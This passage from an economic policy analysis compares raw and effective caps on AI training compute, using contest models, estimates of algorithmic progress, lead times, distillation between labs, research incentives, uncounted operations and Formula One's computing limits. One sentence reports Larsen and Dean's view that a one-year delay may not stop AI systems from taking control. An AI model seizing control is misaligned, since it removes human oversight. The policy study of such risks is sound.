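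Someone who cares only about speed would choose the raw cap in the all-pay rows and the effective cap in the lottery rows. The all-pay result depends on the leader stopping once it passes the laggard's limit, which is unlikely when more capable models also earn more from customers. When each unit of effective compute was worth 0.6 in the earlier example, the leader trained up to 80 under a raw cap of 40. Under an effective cap of 40, both developers would train at the limit. An effective cap fixes the maximum capability, while under a raw cap the maximum depends on how good the leader's algorithms are.

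### Is equality a proper aim?

A leader could reasonably object that it earned its advantage by finding a way to do more with each operation, and that an effective cap would allow it fewer operations as a result. Economists would call this handicapping the favourite. Che and Gale note that a limit applied equally to both sides can substitute for an explicit handicap. Whether an effective cap looks like an equal limit or a handicap depends on whether the regulator measures effective compute or counts operations.

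The usual argument for spending limits in elections does not answer this objection. A Canadian royal commission, which Otsubo quotes, defended limits because they "reduce the potential advantage of those with access to significant financial resources". A raw cap already addresses that concern about money. Few people would want election law to go further and give persuasive candidates smaller budgets than less persuasive ones.

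Levelling the race can also be wasteful. In the all-pay example, the laggard uses 40 operations to build a model that the leader can match with 20, and the laggard's model loses half the time. An effective cap also makes the more careful developer less likely to win if that developer is the leader, and more likely to win if it is the laggard. Che and Gale make a similar point about lobbying, where a cap that helps the weaker side can benefit society if that side represents a large group that has trouble organizing, such as consumers.

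Weightlifting used to break ties in favour of the lighter athlete, which Szech explains by suggesting that the lighter athlete probably had to work harder for the same lift. But the rule did not prevent a stronger athlete from lifting more than a weaker one could.

The better defence of an effective cap is safety rather than fair competition. If a model above some level of capability is dangerous, it is equally dangerous whether its developer used 20 operations or 40 to train it. Similarly, a speed limit applies to a car's speed, however efficient its engine. On this view, the even odds are a side effect of limiting danger, and the leader has no more right to exceed the limit than anyone else.

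The leader also probably did not earn all of its advantage through better research. Companies with more money run more experiments and pay researchers more, so some of today's algorithmic lead comes from having had more money in the past. A developer may also owe some of its efficiency to distilling a stronger model that someone else paid to train. A rule that protected only the earned part of an advantage would have to separate it from the rest, and no existing measure of algorithmic efficiency can do that.

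Under an effective cap, the leader still has a cost advantage. It pays half as much as the laggard for a model of the same quality, which is why it keeps 30 in the all-pay example and the laggard keeps 10. But it loses the right to use its better algorithms to build a more capable model than anyone else may build. That restriction is hard to justify if the cap is meant to make competition fair, but it follows directly if the cap is meant to keep every developer below a dangerous level of capability.

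## Who gains as algorithms improve under a fixed cap

In the races so far, each developer's algorithms stayed fixed. But research will continue under a cap, and every improvement lets a developer get more from its allowance. The benefit may reach all developers, stay with the leader or help the laggard catch up, and each cap works differently in these cases.

### Shared progress, private progress and catching up

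Suppose the leader is twice as efficient as the laggard, and a year of research triples both developers' efficiency. Under a raw cap of 40, the laggard's maximum effective compute rises from 40 to 120 units, and the leader's rises from 80 to 240. The leader is still twice as efficient, so with a prize of 100 it still wins 96 percent of all-pay races and two thirds of lotteries, and both developers spend what they spent before. But the better model's average effective compute in the all-pay race rises from about 33 to about 98. The capped race now produces stronger models than the uncapped race did at the start, when the average was 58.

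Under an effective cap of 40, the best model stays at the same level but takes less compute to train. The laggard now needs 13.3 operations instead of 40, and the leader 6.7 instead of 20. Each still wins half of all-pay races. The laggard's expected payoff rises from 10 to 36.7 and the leader's from 30 to 43.3. The laggard gains more because it needed more compute to begin with.

Shared progress can also turn a loose effective cap into a tight one. Under a cap of 60, the laggard initially cannot afford to train at the cap every time, and the leader wins 75 percent of all-pay races. Once algorithms have improved by a fifth, which takes two months at this rate, training at the cap costs the laggard 50, which is what an even chance of winning is worth. From then on, both train at the cap and have even odds. Total spending jumps from 50 to 75 when this happens, then falls as algorithms improve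 further.

When only one developer makes progress, the ratio changes. The next table starts from a ratio of 2 and shows one change at a time, with both caps at 40 and a prize of 100. The last two columns apply to the all-pay race, where the effective cap keeps the odds even throughout.

| Change | Leader wins, raw cap, all-pay | Leader wins, raw cap, lottery | Leader's bill, effective cap | Laggard's bill, effective cap |
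|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 66.7% | 20 | 40 |
| Both become three times as efficient | 96% | 66.7% | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Leader alone improves by half | 97.3% | 75% | 13.3 | 40 |
| Laggard alone improves by a third | 94.7% | 60% | 20 | 30 |

A private discovery gives the leader a better model under a raw cap but only lowers its costs under an effective one. In a lottery, a laggard under a raw cap gains steadily as it catches up. In an all-pay race, it gains very little until it has closed the whole gap, when its chance of winning jumps to one half.

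Shared progress also erodes a head start from a model trained before the cap. In the earlier example, the laggard's old model put it 20 units ahead, and a leader twice as efficient needed a cap above 20 to overtake it. If both developers' algorithms become three times as efficient, a cap of 6.7 is enough. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, a head start of 10^26 units would last until algorithms had improved a hundredfold, which would take 4.2 years if efficiency tripled each year.

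### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Much of the spread comes from measuring different things.

The low figure describes pretraining, the main training run in which a language model learns to predict text. Scher and colleagues take the figure in their draft agreement from a 2024 study of historical trends. Other long-run estimates are similar. The 22,000-fold gain that an earlier study found between 2012 and 2023 averages about 2.5-fold a year, and the regression on 809 models gave about 3.5-fold.

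Ho and colleagues use benchmark scores, which also reflect what developers add after pretraining, to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. But the estimate depends heavily on the slope they use to convert capability into compute. The same yearly gain in capability would equal a sixfold improvement with the slope from the Llama 2 models and a nearly twentyfold improvement with the slope from Llama 3.1.

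The highest figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, groups models by capability and finds that this compute fell 16- to 26-fold a year in three of the groups. Some of the discussion under the post objects that such figures overstate catch-up progress. It also includes the view that threefold is too low, because estimates based on pretraining leave out distillation and post-training.

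Reproducing a capability is easier than being the first to reach it. A later developer can train on the outputs of a stronger model, skip methods that others have found useless and aim at existing benchmarks. So a 16-fold fall in the compute needed for last year's capability doesn't mean that the best developer could get 16 times as much from the same number of operations this year. A rate of 3 to 6 is more relevant to the most capable model that a raw cap allows, while the catch-up rate is more relevant to how soon many developers can match an existing model, though 60 looks like an extreme value.

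### From an efficiency gap to a lead in time

Political arguments about AI usually express a lead in months. To convert an efficiency ratio into time, let g be the factor by which each developer's effective compute grows in a year. The laggard reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = a, so

lead = ln(a) / ln(g).

Effective compute grows each year by a factor g, which is the growth factor of raw compute multiplied by that of algorithmic efficiency. If raw compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, g is 15, and a developer with twice the algorithmic efficiency of another has a lead equal to 3.1 months of growth. If a cap freezes raw compute, g falls to 3 and the same twofold advantage equals 7.6 months of growth.

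| Efficiency ratio | Raw compute grows 5x, algorithms 3x | Raw compute frozen, algorithms 3x | Raw compute frozen, algorithms 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.8 months | 4.4 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 3.1 months | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 3 | 4.9 months | 12 months | 7.4 months |
| 10 | 10.2 months | 25.2 months | 15.4 months |

A raw cap that binds both developers therefore lengthens the leader's lead in time without changing its lead in effective compute. The odds in both contest models stay the same, but a leader that wanted to hold back a model for safety tests would have 7.6 months instead of 3.1 before the laggard matched it.

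The size of the gap can depend on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the laggard's present performance, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present performance. The two are equal while growth is steady. On the day a cap freezes raw compute, however, the backward-looking gap in the example is still 3.1 months, while the forward-looking gap is already 7.6 months. Published lags are backward-looking, and even these vary widely. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged American ones by between four and 14 months since 2023.

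The formula also gives the growth rate that an estimate implies. The Institute for Progress equates a 16-fold compute advantage with a 13-month lead, which implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. A rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies growth of only 3- to 10-fold a year. Both estimates describe a lead that comes from having more chips, and a raw cap that binds both sides would remove that lead.

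The columns for frozen compute assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate under the cap, which nobody has observed. The measured rates come from years in which training runs were growing quickly, and the value of some improvements only becomes apparent in large runs. If progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a ratio of 2 would be worth more than 20 months. If AI systems took over much of the research and raised the rate to tenfold a year, the same ratio would be worth 3.6 months.

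### Cheaper access and better performance

Cheaper chips and better algorithms both raise the performance that a dollar of training compute buys. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this rise, which determine who benefits when developers have different budgets. The "access effect" lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" raises the performance a developer can reach with any given budget.

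Without a cap, the two effects together let capabilities spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead. A small developer can soon train a model as good as last year's best, but the same improvements let a large developer train a better one. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors in compute will keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

Under a raw cap, the access effect still applies in full. The price performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years, so at that rate the cost of a full allowance halves every two years and more developers can afford one. The performance effect now comes only from better algorithms, because a developer already at the limit is not allowed to use cheaper chips to run more operations. Once a smaller rival can also pay for the full allowance, the first developer to reach a new capability would be the one with the best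 algorithms, which may not be the one with the largest data centres.

A cap on effective compute ends the performance effect for every developer at the limit, because it sets a legal ceiling on performance. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar outcome for tasks with a natural ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so the leading developers have almost nothing left to gain and smaller ones catch up.

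The access effect is strongest under an effective cap. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chip prices follow their usual trend, the cost of training a model at the limit falls by more than three quarters each year. In the earlier race among three developers for a prize of 100, an effective cap of 30 made entry barely worthwhile for the least efficient developer. After a year of threefold progress, that developer would pay 10 instead of 30 to train at the cap, and a race among nine such developers would still leave each with a small expected profit.

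This has a drawback for safety. Pilz and colleagues want governments to watch the largest investors closely, because there is time to build defences between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread. Under a cap on effective compute, many developers could reach the limit within a short time. A regulator would have to choose a limit that is safe even when dozens of developers, including careless ones, have a model at that limit.

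### How a lead leaks away

Algorithmic leads rarely stay private for long. Suppose every improvement the leader makes reaches the laggard after a delay of d years. The laggard's algorithms are then always d years out of date, and if algorithms improve by a factor s each year, the efficiency ratio settles at

a = s^d.

This is the lead-time formula in reverse. With threefold progress a year, a seven-month delay gives a ratio of 1.9 and a one-year delay gives 3. If progress speeds up to sixfold a year and the delay stays at seven months, the ratio rises to 2.8. Faster research therefore favours the leader even if the laggard eventually gets every improvement, unless the leaks speed up as well.

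A delay of about seven months has a precedent. According to Epoch AI, after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information. Several companies likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A rival that knows a method works can avoid searching in the wrong places and has reason to put more people on the problem. But it still needs a new training run to use the method. If that takes three months, the leader's algorithms improve about 1.3-fold in the meantime.

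Ideas spread in both directions between rich and poor developers through published papers and researchers who change employers. This narrows the gap only if more useful ideas pass from the leader to the laggard than the other way. That is probably the case, since the leader has more worth copying.

Some advantages become cheaper with time, so a laggard that waits can get much of the same benefit for less money. According to ChinaTalk, leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and for environments in which models practise tasks, and suppliers often sell the same material more widely months later, at far lower prices.

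Thieves can steal a finished model as well as a method. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A thief that obtained a leader's parameters would have the leader's capability without using any of its own training allowance. A cap on raw or effective compute would not prevent this, since both limit training.

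Leaked algorithmic secrets help the laggard more under a raw compute cap, because they improve its model and its chances against the leader. Under a tight effective compute cap, they only lower its training costs. The leader therefore has more reason to guard its secrets under a raw cap.

### What distillation is worth

Analysts have tried harder to measure distillation than any other leak. Distillation is often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that developers distil their own models into smaller versions and that OpenAI sells tools for doing so. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's models without permission.

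If the American companies are right, this happens on a large scale. Toner's Senate testimony (2026) described an Anthropic report that attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through over 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies. A later Anthropic report attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic's later report also accused Alibaba of using Claude for research on reinforcement learning and model architecture. If so, a rival was using the leader's model to improve its algorithms as well as to obtain training data.

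Message counts measure how much material a company collected, not how much capability it gained. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a controlled comparison in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. A gain on one narrow test is weak evidence about general capability.

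Estimates of distillation's overall effect roughly agree. The Institute for Progress credits it with about 6.5 months of Chinese progress. Hindustan Times puts the Chinese lag at three to six months and cites Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who estimates that the lag could almost double without distillation. By that estimate, distillation shortens the lag by nearly three to six months. At the 13-fold yearly growth implied by the institute's figures, three to six months is a factor of 1.9 to 3.6 in effective compute, which fits the several-fold saving that Epoch AI considers likely. Epoch AI cites the open model Olmo 3 as an upper bound in one case. Olmo 3 was trained with a process that included distillation, and it beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data.

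The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it appears, because they draw on a small body of evidence. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation helps laboratories catch up faster, but considers the effect of the campaigns Anthropic first disclosed very mixed. DeepSeek's part in them was quite small, and much distillation is using a model to clean and refine existing data. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have come close to the American ones only through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation, a view in which it has an obvious commercial interest.

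Recent countermeasures against distillation could provide a better test of its effect. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect systematic collection of outputs. Anthropic reports that this has cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent, according to ChinaTalk. But resellers offer access through foreign proxies, and customers who use a model to write software still see its code and the actions it takes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Chinese lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six. Access to rented chips tightened at the same time, so a longer lag would not show how much of the increase came from restricting distillation.

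Distillation brings a student model closer to its teacher but cannot by itself take it much beyond that teacher, so it can push the efficiency ratio towards 1 without making the laggard the new leader. If a raw cap were set at 10^24 or 10^25 operations, well below the largest existing runs, the best available teachers would be models trained before the cap. The leader and the laggard could both learn from these models, which would raise the capability that both could reach under the cap.

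Distillation has limits. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34 percent. Anson Ho of Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

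### Lowering the cap as algorithms improve

A regulator that wants to limit capability with a raw compute cap has to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improve. Fisheries managers face a slower version of this problem. If they limit the number of boats and days at sea, sonar and satellite navigation still let each boat catch more in a day, which fisheries scientists call technological creep. If fishing power rose by 3 percent a year, it would double in about 23 years, and a manager could correct for it with small, occasional cuts. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would double in less than eight months, and the regulator would have to halve the cap in that time.

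The next table applies this to the limit of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose. They would leave runs below 10^22 operations unmonitored, so the last column shows when the limit would fall to that level.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Cap needed after one year (FLOP) | Time until the cap reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
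| 16x | 6.3 × 10^22 | 1.7 years |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. The draft agreement would not require monitoring a group of chips that small. Lowering the cap would therefore work for a few years at best before the regulator also had to track much smaller computers. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

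Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer by itself cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, or about two years of ordinary progress. A fixed timetable for lowering the cap could not account for such a discovery. If the leader alone had it, an efficiency ratio of 2 would become 14.4, and the leader's chance of winning a lottery under a raw cap would rise from 67 to 94 percent.

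The draft agreement lets its technical body change the limit. The head of that body could change it immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

Either government might want to lower the cap, because doing so limits capability without making the race more equal. With a prize of 100 and an efficiency ratio of 2, cutting the raw cap from 40 to 20 raises the leader's chance of winning the all-pay race from 96 to 99 percent and its expected payoff from 80 to 90. A government that believed its developers were behind would therefore have good reason to refuse the cut. In a lottery, a lower cap does not change the odds and can save both sides money, so the governments would find it easier to agree.

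The regulator would also have to base a raw cap on the leader's algorithms. Suppose it wanted to limit models to 10^25 units of effective compute, and the leader was three times as efficient as the laggard. The raw cap would have to be 3.3 × 10^24, which would hold the laggard to a third of the level the regulator considers safe. An effective cap would let both developers reach that level.

If the raw cap falls exactly as fast as algorithms improve, neither developer's effective compute grows. In the lead-time formula, g is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the lead time is infinite. Shared progress would never bring the laggard to the leader's present level. The laggard could reach it only by closing the algorithmic gap.

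A lower cap can narrow that gap if the leader's methods are better mainly at large scale. In the earlier illustration, the leader was four times as efficient at 10^27 operations but only twice as efficient at 10^24. Lowering the cap from 10^27 to 10^24 would cut its chance of winning a lottery from 80 to 67 percent. The measured difference between modern and early Transformers suggests a smaller effect, since their efficiency ratio shrinks by about a quarter over the same range.

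In the all-pay race, the laggard would not benefit even if a tighter cap substantially narrowed the efficiency gap. If the regulator cut the cap tenfold, from 40 to 4, and this reduced the efficiency ratio from 2 to about 1.6, the leader's chance of winning would still rise from 96 to 99.95 percent.

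## How a cap on operations changes investment in algorithms

Developers improve their algorithmic efficiency by spending money on researchers and experiments, and a cap changes what that spending is worth. Suppose two developers start with the same algorithms and invest in research. Each then learns how efficient both have become before the race begins.

### What a small lead is worth

In an all-pay race without a cap, two equally efficient developers spend as much on average as the prize is worth, so neither expects a profit. If one becomes *a* times as efficient as its rival, its expected profit is V(1 − 1/a), where V is the value of the prize. With a prize of 100 and a 1 percent efficiency advantage, that is about 1.

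Under a raw cap of k < V/2, two equal developers both train at the cap, and each expects V/2 − k. If one of them gets slightly better algorithms, it can slightly exceed its rival's maximum. Its payoff then jumps to V − k/a, which is nearly V − k, and its rival's falls to zero. The next table gives both developers' payoffs for a prize of 100, with the improving developer first.

| Rule | Equal algorithms | One is 1% more efficient | One is twice as efficient |
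|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| Raw cap of 40 | 10 and 10 | 60.4 and 0 | 80 and 0 |
| Effective cap of 40 | 10 and 10 | 10.4 and 10 | 30 and 10 |

Under the raw cap, a 1 percent lead in algorithmic efficiency is worth about 50, and extending that lead to twofold adds only another 20. Without a cap, almost all the value comes from a large lead.

If the developer that spends more on research always ends up slightly ahead, research is an all-pay contest with a prize of V − k, or 60. Two equal developers spend, on average, a combined 60 on this contest. The race that follows costs them about 40 in compute, so they spend 100 in total, the same as they would have spent on compute without a cap. The cap therefore moves 60 from operations to research and saves them nothing. If they could agree to do no research, each would keep 10, so the ban on algorithm research in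 Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would also preserve the savings from the cap.

A bigger budget also becomes an advantage again. If one developer can spend 60 on research and the other only 20, the richer one can guarantee that it has the better algorithms by spending just over 20, which leaves it with about 40.

Real research is less predictable than this, and a 1 percent edge rarely decides who wins, so the lottery contest is a useful check. If p is a developer's chance of winning, its payoff is V·p² without a cap and V·p − k under a cap that binds both developers. A small increase in p is worth 2V·p per unit without a cap and V per unit with one. The cap therefore lowers the value of improving for a leader, whose p is above one half, and raises it for a laggard.

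The next table shows how much a developer gains by doubling its own efficiency, starting from an efficiency ratio of 2 and a prize of 100.

| Who doubles its efficiency | Gain without a cap | Gain under a raw cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader (ratio rises to 4) | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Laggard (ratio falls to 1) | 13.9 | 16.7 |

Without a cap, a leader that pulls further ahead discourages its rival, and both cut their spending from about 22 to 16. A laggard that catches up provokes a closer and more expensive race. The cap holds spending at 10 in every case, so pulling ahead no longer discourages the rival from spending, and catching up no longer makes the race more expensive.

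In the lottery model, the cap does not change the value of a small improvement when the developers start out equal. A 1 percent edge is worth a quarter of a unit with or without the cap. The same is true in the intermediate models as long as r is below 2. A raw cap therefore causes a rush into algorithm research only if very small differences in capability decide who wins.

An effective cap discourages research into algorithms in both models, because once both developers train at the cap, better algorithms only lower costs. In the all-pay race, doubling its efficiency would save a developer 20 under an effective cap of 40, whereas it would gain 50 without a cap. Developers would still invest in making training cheaper, but less than they would invest in winning.

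### What past innovations cost in compute

Spending on research improves algorithms only if researchers can still test their ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute such tests have taken. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and found the paper that introduced each one. For each paper, he estimated the total operations used to train all the models, including those trained only to see what happened without some component. He also recorded the speed of the hardware.

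Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they perform the same mathematics in a more convenient way and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed the computing speed of about 50 H100 chips.

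Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. Either a limit equal to the training compute of the 2019 model GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The counts below are based on the entries in his full list.

| Limit on operations for each innovation | Innovations that fit, out of 36 |
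|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 |
| 10^22 | 24 |
| 10^23 | 29 |
| 10^24 | 36 |

Even the strictest proposed cap on training runs, 10^24 operations, exceeds what any of these papers used for all its experiments together.

The older innovations account for much of this result. Of the eight from 2024, only one took less than 10^22 operations. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold a year. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as getting cheaper chips. If the trend continues, the median innovation of this kind will take about 10^24 operations in 2028, and a cap near that level might then slow research.

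The published experiments also leave out failed attempts, early exploration and later tests at larger scale. If the true compute were ten times higher for every paper, a limit of 10^24 would have allowed 29 of the innovations instead of 36, and a limit of 10^22 would have allowed 18 instead of 24. On the other hand, Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and turn to innovations that suit small models.

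The study also counts every innovation equally, which is harder to correct for. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain they could explain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data. The Transformer was among the innovations on the list that required the least compute, but the Chinchilla study took about 10^23 operations. The list also leaves out post-training and everything that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published.

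A raw cap would also change which innovations are worth finding. Thirteen of the 36 innovations are mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. They mostly let chips do the same calculation faster or in less memory, which saves time and money but adds little or no capability for a fixed number of operations. A developer at the cap would do better to look for methods that produce more capability per operation, even if those methods run slowly or need more memory.

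### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Barnett's figures are compatible with Anson Ho's argument that developers with more compute probably innovate faster because they can run more experiments. Demonstrating a single successful idea may take little compute, but a company has to try many ideas to find it and check that the benefit survives at the scale it cares about. Barnett measured the compute needed for the demonstration, while Ho is mainly concerned with the compute needed for the search, which nobody outside the companies can see.

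The two views differ in how much research would slow if compute fell. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute available for experiments. A tenfold cut would then slow research about 3.2-fold. Research would slow tenfold if experiments were the only bottleneck, and hardly at all if researchers' ideas were. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a related point about capability. Each further step takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less capability than that share suggests.

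### A cap on one run leaves the experiments alone

Most proposals for a raw cap limit the size of a single training run, so a developer may do as many runs below the limit as it can pay for. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. A cap on the largest run would therefore leave most of that research legal.

A cap on operations could even speed up research on algorithms. Developers normally test new methods on small models and hope that the benefit carries over to the large one, because a full-size test would use as much compute as the final run. Under a cap of 10^24 operations, a company that now puts 10^27 operations into one model could instead test methods at full size, training a thousand models at the limit and keeping the best, without having to guess whether an improvement depends on scale.

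A rich laggard gains most from this. The cap stops it from training a larger model than the leader, but it can use the money it saves on the final run to pay for more experiments. This is the research contest modeled above, with experiments as one of the things money buys.

Barnett also considers capping the total operations an AI developer or researcher may use in a given period, for example at 10^21 a month. Experiments and final training runs would then draw on the same allowance. If everyone had the same allowance, a rich developer could not buy more experiments, but it could still pay more for the people who choose them. Such a limit would be far more intrusive, since a regulator would have to account for every chip a developer uses instead of looking for a few enormous runs. Barnett suggests that centralized cloud providers could hand out the allowance or that chips could count operations.

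### Holding research to 15 percent

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, proposes a cap that covers research as well as final training runs. It would limit each company's "capabilities R&D" to a fixed share of its compute, for example 15 percent. Companies could use the rest to serve customers, check for misuse or do safety research.

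A company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the user, the model and the data. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and running existing models to help with any of this. Work that helps both safety and capability counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define the boundary precisely, but they think this is acceptable as long as a company cannot use the exempt compute to make large gains in capability.

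They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration once AI systems do most AI research, by a year. They do not think this would be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use the year to put a more durable agreement in place. The estimate depends on how much research slows with less compute, which Barnett's and Ho's arguments do not settle. In the example disclosure that accompanies the proposal, 64 percent of the company's compute goes to capabilities work. Cutting that share to 15 percent would reduce the compute for this work about 4.3-fold, which under the square-root assumption would make research about half as fast.

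Like the minimum shares described earlier, a percentage preserves the differences in total compute between companies. It also lets research compute grow with a company's stock of chips, so a company that doubled its stock every year would return to its original amount of research compute in about two years.

The share rule also favours companies that already sell a lot. A company that wants one more chip for research has to acquire almost seven and use the rest for something else. That is easy for a company with many paying customers, because the other chips can earn revenue by serving them. A young company with excellent algorithms and few customers would find it much harder.

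The AI Futures Project's earlier plan for minimum shares, from August 2026, described how a company could get around such a rule by selling compute to an outside firm as ordinary customer service, having that firm use it to generate training data, and buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. It also concedes that a constant percentage adds most of its delay while AI systems are still relatively weak, when delay is least useful. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, also wants to gain time in the critical period, and argues for layered limits, changing over time, on all compute for AI research instead of outright pauses.

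### Operations that nobody counts

Any cap on training compute needs a rule for which operations count as training. The usual method adds up the compute used in pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, lists several other uses of compute that improve a model but are left out of this sum.

Companies increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing this text took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget, an unusually high share. The European Union's AI Act counts such compute, while President Biden's executive order did not. Companies now also use models to build whole practice environments, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. The existing rules do not clearly cover the compute used for this. The usual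 count also omits the teacher model's compute in distillation.

Reinforcement learning often needs a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's answers. To build one, a company may generate and grade millions of answers. OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a general-purpose answer checker with much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the usual sum of training compute includes none of the compute used to build them.

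A company can also spend compute after training ends. A model that works longer on each question, searches the web or runs its own code can do things it otherwise could not. A cap on training compute does not limit any of this. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them.

Uncounted operations affect the race in the same way as better algorithms, because both raise the capability a developer gets from each counted operation. But uncounted operations cost money, so the richer developer can buy more of them. A raw cap therefore removes the advantage of having more money only to the extent that the count is complete. In the all-pay race, where a 1 percent edge is worth 50, developers would spend heavily to exploit even a small omission in the counting rule.

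Even if a cap counted every operation, some kinds of operations would still be more useful than others. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. With reasoning training and longer reasoning before each answer, the score on graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that using the same amount for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Under a raw cap, developers would shift operations to whichever stage of training improves the model most per operation. A developer that recognized a better split before its rivals would have higher algorithmic efficiency without inventing any new methods.

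### Formula One's limits on simulation

Formula One has limited its teams' computing for more than a decade. To design their cars, teams simulate airflow with computational fluid dynamics (CFD) and test scale models in wind tunnels. The sport's governing body, the FIA, restricts both so that the richest teams cannot gain an unbeatable advantage.

For 2014, the FIA put wind tunnel testing and computational fluid dynamics (CFD) under a single limit. According to Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014*, a formula combined a team's wind tunnel hours with the processing it used for CFD in each eight-week period, and the limit cut testing to nearly a third of what an earlier agreement had allowed. Each team could choose how to divide its allowance between the two.

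The formula for processing counted a chip's theoretical peak of floating-point operations, so teams had a reason to look for chips with a low peak that still did the job well. In a case study by the chip maker AMD, Mercedes's head of aerodynamic software recalls a custom processor from around 2012 called "Fangio", an ordinary AMD server chip with limited floating-point capacity. He describes it as "pushing the boundaries of the regulations". A simulation that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory loses little speed on such a chip, and each hour uses less of the allowance.

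The current rules, in FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), measure computing use by multiplying the number of processor cores by the running time in hours and the clock speed in gigahertz. They no longer count floating-point operations, so a chip's floating-point rating makes no difference. The standard allowance is 6 million of these units in each of six periods a year, enough to run about 1,500 cores at 3 gigahertz for eight weeks. A separate limit allows 2,000 new car shapes per period.

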